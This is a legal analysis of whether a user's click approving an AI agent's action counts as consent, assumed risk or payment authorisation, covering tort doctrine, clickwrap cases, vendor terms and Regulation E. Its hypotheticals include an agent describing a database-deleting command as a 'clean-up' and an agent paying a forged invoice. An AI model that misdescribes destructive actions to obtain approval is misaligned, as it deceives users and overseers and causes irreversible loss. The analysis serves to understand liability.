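# Whether approving an AI agent's action is legal consent or assumed risk

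## What has a person done, in law, when they click approve?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or paying bills, rather than only producing text. Before a risky step, many agents show an approval prompt, a dialog that asks a person for permission. When an approved action causes harm, the click becomes evidence in the dispute over who should bear the loss.

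No court appears to have ruled yet on what clicking "approve" on an AI agent's action means in law. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with similar acts, such as clicking "I agree", confirming a bank transfer, or holding out an arm for a vaccination. Much of that law is settled, but how it applies to AI agents has to be inferred.

### From proposal to execution

When an AI agent proposes an action, the program that controls its tools checks the proposal against a set of rules. If the rules call for a person, the program displays the proposal, and the person clicks to approve or reject it. If the person approves, the program executes the action, usually at once.

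Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a typical approval prompt. It gives a plain-English description ("Run the test suite") and the literal command (`npm test`), then asks whether to proceed. The person can approve, approve and stop further questions about commands of that form, approve and hand later reviews to software, or refuse. They wrote neither the description nor the command, so they have to either trust that the description matches the command or read the command and know what it does.

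Unlike a plain yes, "Don't ask again" is a standing approval, meaning permission given in advance for a class of actions. Claude Code saves it as a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Such rules can allow more than the user expects. In Anthropic's example, a rule allowing any command that begins with `devbox run` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, an instruction to delete a whole folder.

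People can also end up with a standing approval without answering any prompt. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic shows a notice the first time this happens, and warns that the mode does not guarantee safety. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex normally edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but stops for approval before it reaches the network or edits files elsewhere. One setting turns the prompts off, and another, nicknamed "yolo", also removes the technical barriers. It is harder to say whether a person has approved anything by leaving a default unchanged than by clicking yes. Logs may help, because Codex can record whether each approval came from the user or from the configuration, though this logging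 is off by default.

Payments have the same split. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by agents, the user either approves the finished checkout after seeing it, or approves a set of constraints in advance and leaves the agent to complete a purchase that fits them. In both cases the approval must happen on a "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional code with no language model behind it, because the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. This produces signed records that the parties can use in a dispute as evidence of what each of them saw, but the specification does not cover how the dispute should be decided.

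### Two invented losses

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to free up space on her company's servers. The agent proposes a command that it describes as a "clean-up" of unused resources, and she clicks yes. The command deletes the production database, which holds customers' orders and records, and the company loses $100,000 before it is running again. Agents have destroyed live data in real cases too.

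Suppose a consumer in Britain lets an agent handle his household bills. A fraudster emails him an invoice that looks like his builder's but carries the fraudster's bank details. The agent treats it as genuine and proposes paying £2,400. The prompt shows the builder's name and a plausible amount. He approves, and the money goes to the fraudster.

Both people clicked approve, but each did so on a false belief. The agent's own description of what it was about to do misled the developer, while an outsider deceived the consumer by deceiving the agent.

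### Five legal descriptions of one click

Lawyers could describe either click in at least five ways. Three of the five belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract.

| The click as | What it takes | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a contract | Agreement to terms, as with clickwrap (online terms accepted by clicking a button or ticking a box) | The terms decide. An exculpatory clause, by which one party gives up claims in advance, can leave all of it with the user |
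| Authorisation of a payment | An act or authority that makes the payment count as the customer's own | The customer bears all of it, unless a separate rule grants a refund |
| Consent in tort | Willingness that particular conduct occur | There is no wrong, so the claim fails |
| Assumption of risk | Knowledge of a danger and voluntary acceptance of it | The claim fails |
| Careless conduct | Failure to take reasonable care of one's own interests | Damages fall by the user's share of responsibility |

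The choice matters because the first four can shift the whole loss, whereas carelessness only divides it. Suppose a court finds that the vendor that supplied the agent negligently caused the $100,000 loss, but that the developer bears 30 per cent of the responsibility because she did not read the command. Under comparative fault, which most American states apply and English lawyers call contributory negligence, her company recovers $70,000. If the court instead treats her click as consent or assumption of risk, the company recovers nothing.

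None of the five fits perfectly. Contract is the natural description when the click buys something. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a purchase as classic online contracting if the agent fills a basket and waits for an explicit yes. But a prompt to approve a command contains no terms. If the developer has signed away her claims against the vendor, she probably did so weeks earlier, when she opened her account. Authorisation suits the consumer's payment but doesn't help the developer.

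Consent in tort law differs from consent in the ordinary sense. Much of the American law on it is set out in the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that courts often follow, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. Under a 2019 draft of part of the *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, effective consent rules out liability for conduct that would otherwise be an intentional tort. The Institute has since adopted the new Restatement, as Simons (2026) notes in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*. Kenneth Simons, its chief reporter, sets a low bar for consent in an earlier paper, *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. The person need not want the thing to happen. A host who invites a dull guest out of duty, hoping for a refusal, has still consented to the visit. The person also need not know the legal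 effect of consenting. A footballer who believes he can sue over an ordinary tackle unless he has signed a release is wrong. So a person who clicked approve would have a weak argument in saying they never meant to give up their rights, at least under American consent doctrine.

But the doctrine has a limit that helps the developer. It evolved around deliberate intrusions such as a blow, a confinement or an entry onto land. The nearest equivalents for deleted data are trespass to chattels and conversion, the torts of interfering with other people's movable property. The American Law Institute's *Chapter 2 Consent. Scope Note*, from the same draft, extends the consent principles to those torts only "with appropriate modifications". A vendor whose agent wipes a database usually did not intend to wipe it, so the complaint will more likely be that the vendor built or tested the product carelessly.

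For careless or reckless conduct, the corresponding defence is assumption of risk, which bars recovery under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965). This defence depends on the danger the person accepted, whereas consent depends on the conduct they permitted. The tests for assumption of risk differ by country. According to Simons, English and Canadian courts apparently also require that the person intended to waive the right to sue.

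### What the yes covers

CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a chapter of a teaching casebook, reprints section 892A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, a person must consent "to the particular conduct, or to substantially the same conduct". If they attach a condition, or a limit of time or place, the consent is effective only within it. Consent can also end, normally when the person withdraws it.

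A saved permission rule fits these terms fairly easily, as consent restricted to a class of actions, which the user can withdraw by deleting the rule. The `devbox run` rule is harder to interpret because its text covers a deletion that its author may never have had in mind. A court applying section 892A would have to choose between the class as written and as the user reasonably understood it, and the section does not settle which.

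What a person privately thought may not matter. Under section 892, words or conduct that another person reasonably understands as consent are as effective as actual consent, a rule lawyers call apparent consent. The standard illustration is *O'Brien v. Cunard* (Massachusetts, 1891). A ship's surgeon told a passenger that she should be vaccinated. She replied that she had been vaccinated before, then held up her arm. The court held that the surgeon could rely only on her outward behaviour. Scholars quoted by CALI later read the trial record and found that she was a frightened seventeen-year-old who could not leave until the surgeon let her pass, which makes the case an awkward basis for any theory of free choice. Courts still apply the rule. In the Vermont Superior Court's *Mansfield Heliflight, Inc. v. Beta Technologies, Inc* (2023), a company that had objected to losing a piece of land later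 moved its equipment off without protest. The judge wrote that "it does not matter whether Mansfield truly consented" and rejected the company's trespass claim.

This looks bad for the developer, because pressing "yes" is about as plain an outward act as there is. But apparent consent protects someone who actually understood the behaviour as consent, and the only immediate recipient of a click on an approval prompt is a program. A court would probably impute that understanding to the vendor that designed the dialog, but that is a guess.

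The larger question is what the developer approved. The vendor can argue that she approved running the exact command on the screen, and that the loss of the database was a consequence of that conduct. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2023), quotes section 892B of the Restatement, which makes consent effective "for all consequences of the conduct". The developer can argue that she permitted a clean-up, and that destroying live records is not substantially the same conduct. Both readings are defensible. The vendor's strongest evidence is the literal command on the screen, and the developer's is the description above it.

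Under section 892B, her consent is also ineffective for the unexpected harm if she was substantially mistaken about the nature of the intrusion or the extent of the harm to be expected, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation. The mistake must concern the intrusion or the harm itself. For example, someone who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who poses as an ordinary diner is not, even if the owner would have refused to admit a critic. The Ninth Circuit used both examples in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) and admitted that these are "fine and sometimes incoherent distinctions".

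*Theofel* is the closest of these cases to software. A party to a lawsuit sent his opponents' internet provider a grossly overbroad and invalid subpoena, and the provider posted 339 emails for him to read. The opponents sued, but a lower court dismissed their case, ruling that the provider had authorised the access and noting that the subpoena itself mentioned the right to object. The appeal judges interpreted a federal statute on stored messages using the trespass rules, and reversed the dismissal. They considered the provider's chance to refuse immaterial because the subpoena had deceived it about the kind of access it was granting. By the same reasoning, offering a "No" button would not make an approval valid if a false description had produced it.

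How much this helps the developer depends on who made the false statement and whether they meant to deceive. The subpoena's senders had acted in bad faith, and the Ninth Circuit declined to extend its ruling to people who were merely negligent about the other side's mistake, partly because the statute was also a criminal one. A vendor whose model mislabels a command usually hasn't deceived anyone on purpose. The developer's lawyers would argue that the label is the vendor's own statement, made through its product. They could cite a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answers about bereavement fares and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The decision, which the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit summarises in a 2026 survey of the field, gives them some support, though it was not a consent case.

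The same wording leads to a different result for the forged invoice. The fraudster could never rely on the consumer's click as a defence, but a vendor or bank that neither made the misrepresentation nor knew of the mistake is in a stronger position. A British court would in any case look to payment rules before American tort principles.

### Authority, and why it is only an analogy

Agency law determines when one person's act binds another, called the principal. Actual authority covers only what the principal has communicated to the agent, in words or by implication. In Open Casebook's example, a person told to repair a car's brakes needs no separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket, but nobody would read the instruction as permission to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the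 principal said or did, that the agent may act.

These terms apply fairly easily to software. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's explicit command or settings could show express authority, and that repeatedly letting an agent perform one kind of task could show implied authority. A merchant with a signed record of the user's approval would have a good argument for apparent authority. A user who knowingly keeps the goods from an unauthorised purchase may have ratified it, which has the same effect as authorising it beforehand.

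But an agency relationship requires two parties who both agree to it, and software cannot agree to anything because it is not a legal person. A human agent who exceeds instructions can be sued for it, while an AI agent has no money and cannot appear in court, so the user, the vendor or the outsider must bear the loss. Rida reaches a similar position from European law, which treats the agent as a technical means of expressing somebody's will. A purchase beyond the user's mandate generally does not bind the user, subject again to apparent authority, and the user's recourse for the overreach is against the company that supplied the tool.

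Agency law can apply more directly when the supposed agent is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent.

### Three different disputes

The legal effect of the click depends on who is suing whom. The developer's dispute is with her vendor, and contract terms, consent, assumption of risk and carelessness are all relevant. The consumer may also have a complaint against his vendor, but he will go first to his bank, where authorisation matters most. If an agent had bought him the wrong sofa, his dispute would be with the merchant, over contract and authority.

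The third group is outsiders, who did not approve anything. An approval can be valid between a user and a vendor but have no effect against anyone else. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Frankfurt Kurnit quotes the court as saying that the agent acted "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The customers' permission did not substitute for Amazon's. The dispute then went to the Ninth Circuit.

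The developer's customers, whose records were lost with the database, are outsiders too. Her approval is not their consent unless they had authorised her to consent for them, and the terms between her and the vendor do not bind them. If they sue her company, her click may even help them, as evidence that someone had the chance to stop the command and let it run. In California, neither she nor the vendor could argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, because AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes that defence from anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

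## Do a vendor's terms of service put the agent's mistakes on the user?

Vendors usually try to make users responsible for the agent's mistakes through the terms of service that users accept when opening an account. For the developer whose agent deleted the production database, these terms are probably a bigger obstacle than the approval prompt. But they only protect the vendor if she agreed to them in a way that courts recognise, and if no rule of public policy or consumer law prevents their enforcement. In the United States, the vendor has a good chance of meeting both conditions. In Britain and the EU, consumer law overrides much of the contract.

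### When a click makes a contract

American courts apply ordinary contract principles to online terms. If the user never read the terms, the business has to prove that its site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement. Courts routinely enforce "clickwrap", where the user clicks to accept the terms, and consistently refuse to enforce "browsewrap", where a site treats using it as agreement. Many lawsuits concern "sign-in wrap", where a link to the terms sits near a button that people need to press anyway, such as "Continue".

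In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users downloaded a free program by clicking a "Download" button. The page mentioned licence terms only below the button, where users had to scroll to see them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found no agreement, because a reasonable person would not have known that clicking meant accepting anything. The same court found agreement in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). Uber's registration screen was uncluttered and fitted on a phone without scrolling. Beneath the "Register" button, a sentence with a blue link told users that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms. Users were also entering card details for a continuing service, and people expect terms when they do that.

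The federal appeals court that covers California was stricter in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022). It found the website's notice too hard to see, because the type was tiny and grey and the link, though underlined, was the same grey. It also held that a click counts as agreement only if the site explicitly tells the user that it will. The notice said "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", but the buttons were labelled "Continue" or "This is correct, Continue!", and nothing told users that pressing them counted as agreement.

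That rule decided *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc.* (2025), also from the Ninth Circuit. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial fitness subscription by clicking through four pages, three of which had a small link to the terms. On one of them, the notice that clicking meant agreeing was below a Facebook sign-up option that someone using email had no reason to look at. The next page tied agreement to "signing up", but its button read "Continue". The last had "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button marked "Redeem now". The majority held that three faulty notices do not equal a proper one. Judge Jay Bybee dissented because he thought someone who had passed three notices, clicked each time and entered a card number had plainly agreed.

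Weeks later, the Ninth Circuit decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). People had paid between $1 and $5 to ask an expert a question, then found they had been enrolled in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. They had seen different versions of the payment page. One had small grey text on a grey background, away from the "Start my trial" button. Another had more readable text, but it was still in the wrong place. A third had an "I agree" box that JustAnswer had already ticked, so users only had to press "Connect now". The court held that none of these versions formed a contract, but added that it might have decided differently if users had ticked the box themselves. By the same reasoning, when an agent starts with approval prompts switched off, leaving them off is probably weak proof that the user agreed to unsupervised actions.

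Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion in *Godun*, also wrote separately to criticise the rule he had applied. He thinks it comes close to requiring specific words, which paper contracts have never needed, and that the Second Circuit is right to accept a bare "I agree" where the context makes the meaning reasonable. The same screen might therefore bind a user in New York but not one in California.

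Businesses can meet even the strict version with one sentence. Law professor Eric Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* describes *Morrison v. Yippee Entertainment*, an August 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a subscription site's terms. The link to the terms was bright blue and directly above the "Start subscription" button, and the notice told users that clicking meant agreeing. ClassPass has since won as well. Goldman's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026) discusses a district court ruling that ClassPass's terms bound another customer, who had created an account through Facebook. The link to the terms was bold, underlined and in its own paragraph.

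### What the vendors' terms cover

The agents section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated November 2026) makes users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. The American version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is blunter: "You are responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions." Actions are whatever the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or processing data. Users also acknowledge that Actions may contain errors and that they should not rely on Actions without checking them independently.

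The caps on liability matter more in practice. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, cap the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. OpenAI's separate *Europe Terms of Use* also cover Britain. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have separate European and British editions, but Anthropic has since replaced the British one.

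| Terms | Cap on the vendor's liability | Does the user indemnify the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100 | Businesses only |
| OpenAI, Europe and Britain, consumers | No fixed sum | No |
| OpenAI, Europe and Britain, business use | 12 months' fees or $100 | Yes, if a business or organisation |
| Anthropic, American consumer terms | Six months' fees or $100 | Yes, broadly |
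| Anthropic, EU consumers | Six months' fees or €100, with exceptions | No general indemnity |
| Anthropic, British consumers (May 2025) | Six months' fees or £100, with exceptions | No general indemnity |

Suppose the developer pays $200 a month for an individual plan, and a court would otherwise award her the $70,000 left after the deduction for her carelessness. The cap would reduce that to $2,400 under OpenAI's terms and $1,200 under Anthropic's US terms. She might get less, because both documents also exclude certain kinds of damages, and OpenAI's exclusions include lost data.

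Both companies write that people agree to the terms by using the service. On its own, that sentence is browsewrap. In a dispute, the vendor would need to prove what its sign-up screen looked like when the developer opened her account. But a well-designed screen and decent records would be enough.

Her employer would normally have a business contract instead. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover organisations that connect their own software to its models. These terms limit liability to 12 months' fees and rule out claims for consequential losses such as lost profits or lost data, according to *Limitation of Liability Cap*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks online terms. ConductAtlas finds caps on 285 of the 352 platforms it follows, so they are ordinary in software contracts. The type of plan can matter more than the type of work. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude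 Code on its Free, Pro and Max plans, so an American freelancer who runs it on a client's database under a personal subscription may face a business-sized loss under a consumer contract.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and it matters when outsiders sue. If the customers whose records vanished sued Anthropic, a user on the American consumer terms would have promised to reimburse it for claims related to her use of the service, including legal fees, with no cap on what she owes. Businesses seem to promise Anthropic less, since the clause ConductAtlas quotes covers only claims about the business's own data and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

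The sentence making the user responsible for "all Actions" probably protects the vendor less than it seems to. It could mean that the user must keep the agent within the law, or that she is responsible to third parties for what it does. Under either reading, she doesn't give up a claim against the vendor for building the agent carelessly, and American courts tend to read releases of a party's own negligence narrowly. The disclaimers and liability caps are a bigger obstacle to such a claim. Anthropic's mention negligence by name, but OpenAI's cap covers liability "under these terms" without mentioning negligence, so the developer's lawyer could argue that a negligence claim falls outside it.

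### What American courts refuse to enforce

In most American states, people can sign away claims for ordinary negligence in advance. California's best-known exception comes from *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). A patient had to sign a release before a university hospital would admit him, and the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce it because the contract affected the public interest. The court listed features that point that way, and a contract need not have all of them:

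- The business is of a kind that suits public regulation.
- The service is of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity.
- The business is open to any member of the public, or anyone who meets set standards.
- It has a decisive advantage in bargaining strength.
- It uses a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence.
- The customer's person or property comes under its control.

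Consumer AI agents share several of these features. The terms are standard, nearly anyone can sign up, and users cannot pay for more protection. Necessity is the hardest feature to show, because courts have often upheld releases for gyms and ski slopes, and a coding agent looks closer to those than to a hospital, at least until people cannot do their jobs without one. The vendor's control is arguable. The agent works inside the user's files, but the vendor can reply that the approval prompt left the user in charge of each risky step. That reply is weaker if the user had given standing approval.

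Gross negligence is a more promising argument. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a disabled girl drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that an advance release generally cannot cover gross negligence, meaning a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm company's dispatcher had misunderstood a phone call and ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that gross negligence defeats a clause that limits damages to a nominal sum as well as one that excludes them. A $100 cap looks nominal beside a $100,000 loss. Whether the vendor was grossly negligent would depend largely on what it knew. One badly described command is probably an ordinary mistake, but if the vendor had received repeated reports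 of its agent labelling deletions as clean-ups and did nothing, the developer would have a real argument for gross negligence.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable. In California, the person challenging the term must show both an unfair process, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form or a hidden term, and an unfairly one-sided result, though a stronger showing of one can make up for a weaker showing of the other. A consumer could argue that Anthropic's American consumer terms are one-sided, since they put no limit on the user's indemnity but cap Anthropic's liability at six months' fees. A company with its own lawyers and a choice of suppliers would have a much harder time making this argument, because judges expect businesses to protect their own interests.

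Many of these arguments may never reach a judge. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe send most disputes, except small claims, to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating the account. Users also give up the right to bring class actions. Public rulings on agents' mistakes may therefore be slow to arrive.

### Fairness rules in Britain and the EU

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 applies nearly the same test to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly.

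The British Act also bans some terms outright. A business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Nor can it exclude its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, or cap its liability below the price the consumer paid. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content because the supplier did not take reasonable care, the supplier must repair the damage or pay compensation, and any term restricting that remedy has to pass the fairness test. This remedy could cover someone whose agent deleted family photos, though it is unclear whether a court would class an agent as digital content, a service or both.

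The householder who paid the forged invoice has a harder case. He would need to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, for example by letting an emailed invoice override the builder's saved bank details. If he did, the vendor could rely on a £100 cap against his £2,400 loss only if the cap passed the fairness test. Caps are not automatically unfair, so the result is hard to predict.

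The vendors' terms deal with these rules differently. OpenAI promises European consumers reasonable skill and care, accepts responsibility for losses that its breach causes or that were reasonably foreseeable, and lets them sue in their local courts. Anthropic keeps its €100 cap for EU consumers but exempts fraud, death or injury caused by its negligence, and any other liability it cannot lawfully limit. That last exemption may make much of the cap ineffective, so a consumer who reads only the €100 figure could easily give up on a valid claim.

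Much of this protection does not cover commercial use. OpenAI's European terms include a business addendum that restores the 12-month cap, adds the indemnity and applies California law. Anthropic's European and British consumer terms forbid business use altogether. British companies can normally challenge an unreasonable liability clause in a supplier's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, but a choice of California law may prevent that Act from applying.

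### Sign-up and approval prove different things

Accepting a vendor's terms and approving an agent's action are separate acts, and different people may perform them. In a company, a manager may accept the vendor's contract, and the developer who answers the agent's approval prompts may never see it.

The click at sign-up can prove that the user agreed in advance to a general division of losses, but not that anyone knew about the command that wiped the database, because that command did not exist yet. The warning that Actions may contain errors is not enough either, because a user can be aware of a notice without accepting the risk.

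Clicking the approval prompt proves that someone using a particular account allowed a specific action at a specific time and, if the logs are good, what was on the screen. The click would fail as acceptance of the vendor's terms for the same reason as "Redeem now". It is also unlikely to fix a faulty sign-up. In *Godun*, the Ninth Circuit gave no weight to texts and emails that customers received after signing up, because the messages arrived separately from the transaction and did not look like contracts.

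A vendor could try to make one click both approve the action and accept responsibility for it by adding a line to the prompt, such as "By clicking Yes, you accept all responsibility for the result." That might pass the test for assent, but the limits on gross negligence and unfair terms would still apply. A user who is halfway through a task with software she has already paid for also has little real choice, which supports an argument that the term is unconscionable.

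The two acts are connected, however, through the duty of oversight that OpenAI places on users. If the developer approved the command without reading it, the vendor can use her click as evidence that she broke her promise to review the agent's actions. If there is a record of her opening the full command and asking what it would delete before she approved it, the click is evidence in her favor, because she did what the terms required.

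### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Agents also accept terms themselves, for example when one opens an account with a shop to buy something. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a US model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts, at least in part, without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or what terms resulted, and a program can also form a contract with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

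Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed, but it leaves open whose agreement the click was, so disputes are likely to be about attribution. UETA's official comments describe a program as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also recognize that programs might one day act more autonomously, and leave courts room to adapt. If the agent is treated as a tool, a user who tells it to buy running shoes has probably accepted the shop's terms, since the purchase requires accepting them. If he only asked the agent to compare prices and it signed him up for a subscription, the shop has a much weaker case.

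The test of conspicuous notice fits agents badly because it depends on what a reasonably prudent person would notice, and software that processes a page's text can pick up pale grey print as easily as black. The closest precedent is probably *Register.com v. Verio* (2004). Verio used automated software to collect the contact details of new website owners from Register.com every day, and the terms of use appeared only after each query. The Second Circuit held that the terms bound Verio because the people at Verio knew about them. But a consumer whose agent ticks a box for him usually knows nothing about the terms. A court could treat whatever the agent processed as notice to him, or it could excuse him from terms that would have bound him if he had clicked the box himself without reading them.

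E-SIGN may give the user another argument. When a law entitles consumers to information in writing, E-SIGN lets a business supply it electronically only if the consumer has consented in a way that reasonably demonstrates that they can open it. If an agent ticks the consent box, that shows the agent can open the information but not that the consumer can.

A shop cannot rely on the vendor's terms alone to hold a user to an agent's mistaken purchase. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for transactions made on their behalf, but that is a promise to OpenAI. The shop is not a party to it, so it would normally have to prove its own contract with the user. Even then, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets people undo some electronic errors.

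## When does US law treat a payment as the customer's own?

A US bank's duty to refund a disputed payment depends on whether the payment counts as the customer's own, and the test varies with how the money moved. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards, bank apps and most other electronic payments from consumers' accounts. Credit cards have separate rules. Business payments come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. Courts disagree about which rules cover a wire transfer from a consumer's online account.

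### Payments made by someone else

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through rules called Regulation E. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank must then bear most or all of the loss if the consumer reports the transfer in time.

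These rights are much harder to lose than a claim against a software vendor. If a customer carelessly writes her PIN on the back of her debit card, the bank cannot increase her liability because of it. The Act also forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

The main exception concerns people the customer trusted. Under Regulation E, if a consumer gives someone an "access device" (a card, code or other means of getting into an account), that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

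Suppose a man gives his sister his debit card and PIN to withdraw $50, and she withdraws $500. The bank does not have to refund any of it, though he can try to recover $450 from her. If he then tells the bank that she may no longer use the card, it becomes responsible only for what she withdraws after that. This is harsher on him than ordinary agency law, under which her actual authority would have stopped at $50, but it spares the bank from investigating private arrangements it could not have known about. It is unsettled how this exception applies to a customer who gives a password to an AI agent, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits over such tools.

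### How quickly the customer has to report a theft

When a thief uses a lost or stolen access device, the customer's liability depends on when she tells the bank. If she reports the loss or theft within two business days of learning of it, she is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, she can be liable without limit for further transfers made after the 60 days and before she reports.

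*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example of how the amounts add up. A thief steals a debit card on January 1, and its owner notices the same day. The thief takes $100 on January 2 and $600 on January 6. On January 30 the bank sends a statement showing both withdrawals. The thief takes another $400 on April 10, and the owner reports the theft on April 11.

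She bears $900 of the $1,100. This consists of $50 of the first withdrawal, $450 of the second, and all of the third, which happened more than 60 days after the statement. Reporting earlier would have saved her most of that:

| Date of report | Taken by then | Customer bears | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| February 15 | $700 | $500 | $200 |
| April 11 | $1,100 | $900 | $200 |

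To charge a customer the higher amounts, the bank has to prove, for each later withdrawal, that a prompt report would have prevented it. It also has to allow extra time if circumstances such as a hospital stay delayed her report. The $50 and $500 tiers apply only if the thief used an access device. If somebody debits her account without one, she owes nothing as long as she reports it within the 60 days.

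### One lie, two results

Suppose a caller claims to be from a woman's bank and persuades her that her savings are in danger. In one version, she reads him the security code that the bank has just texted her, and he uses it to send himself $2,000. In another, she opens her banking app and sends $2,000 to an account that he says is safe. The lie and the amount she loses are the same in both versions.

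In the first version, the transfer is unauthorised even though she gave the caller the code. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) acknowledges that the regulation's plain wording supports the argument that she furnished him with access by doing so. But the official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the access device by fraud, and the FAQs apply this to a caller who impersonates the bank and obtains a confirmation code. If she reports the transfer promptly, she should lose no more than $50.

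In the second version, she gets nothing back under Regulation E. An unauthorised transfer has to come from someone other than the consumer, and she sent this one herself. The caller's lie doesn't change who sent it. Under the commentary, a withdrawal that a robber forces a customer to make at a cash machine counts as unauthorised, but there is no similar rule for customers whom a fraudster tricks into paying.

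Such a lie might have invalidated her consent in tort law, but under payments law a payment can still be the customer's own even if she was completely wrong about who would receive the money.

A bank's own confirmation prompt could fall between the two versions. Suppose the caller already has her password and sets up the transfer himself, and the bank's app then asks her to approve it. She taps "approve" because he tells her this will cancel a fraudulent payment. She can argue that he initiated the transfer and tricked her into completing the security check, much as if she had read out a code. The bank can argue that her tap was the instruction to pay. I think her argument fits the wording of the definition better, because initiating a payment more naturally means setting it up, but a court could go either way.

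Customers who sent the money themselves must rely on law other than the Act, and their results have been mixed. Jeffrey Maas, aged 76, lost $390,000 to a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. His bank, PNC, denies that it had any obligation to intervene, but a state judge has let his lawsuit go forward, according to *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026). A federal judge in New York dismissed a similar claim by a Texan who had lost nearly $4 million of his family trusts' money to a romance scam, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

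New York's attorney general is also suing the operator of Zelle, a service for instant payments between bank accounts, for allegedly enabling more than $1 billion in scams. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case (Pape, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*, 2026). That ruling and the one in Maas's case only let the claims continue. Congress has not settled the question either. That same month, the Republican majority on the House committee responsible for banking declined to make banks bear the losses from scam payments that customers authorised (Pape, *GOP fraud plan*, 2026).

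### Does the CFPB's guidance still stand?

The FAQs appear to still be in force. The CFPB revoked nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, does not list the FAQs as withdrawn. They were still on the bureau's website in June.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since become less willing to extend the Act, though. In March 2025 it dropped its own case against Zelle's operator and three large banks. Two months later it withdrew a proposal to apply the Act to newer ways of paying, such as stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). It told the industry that it was still evaluating whether more guidance on electronic transfers was necessary (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

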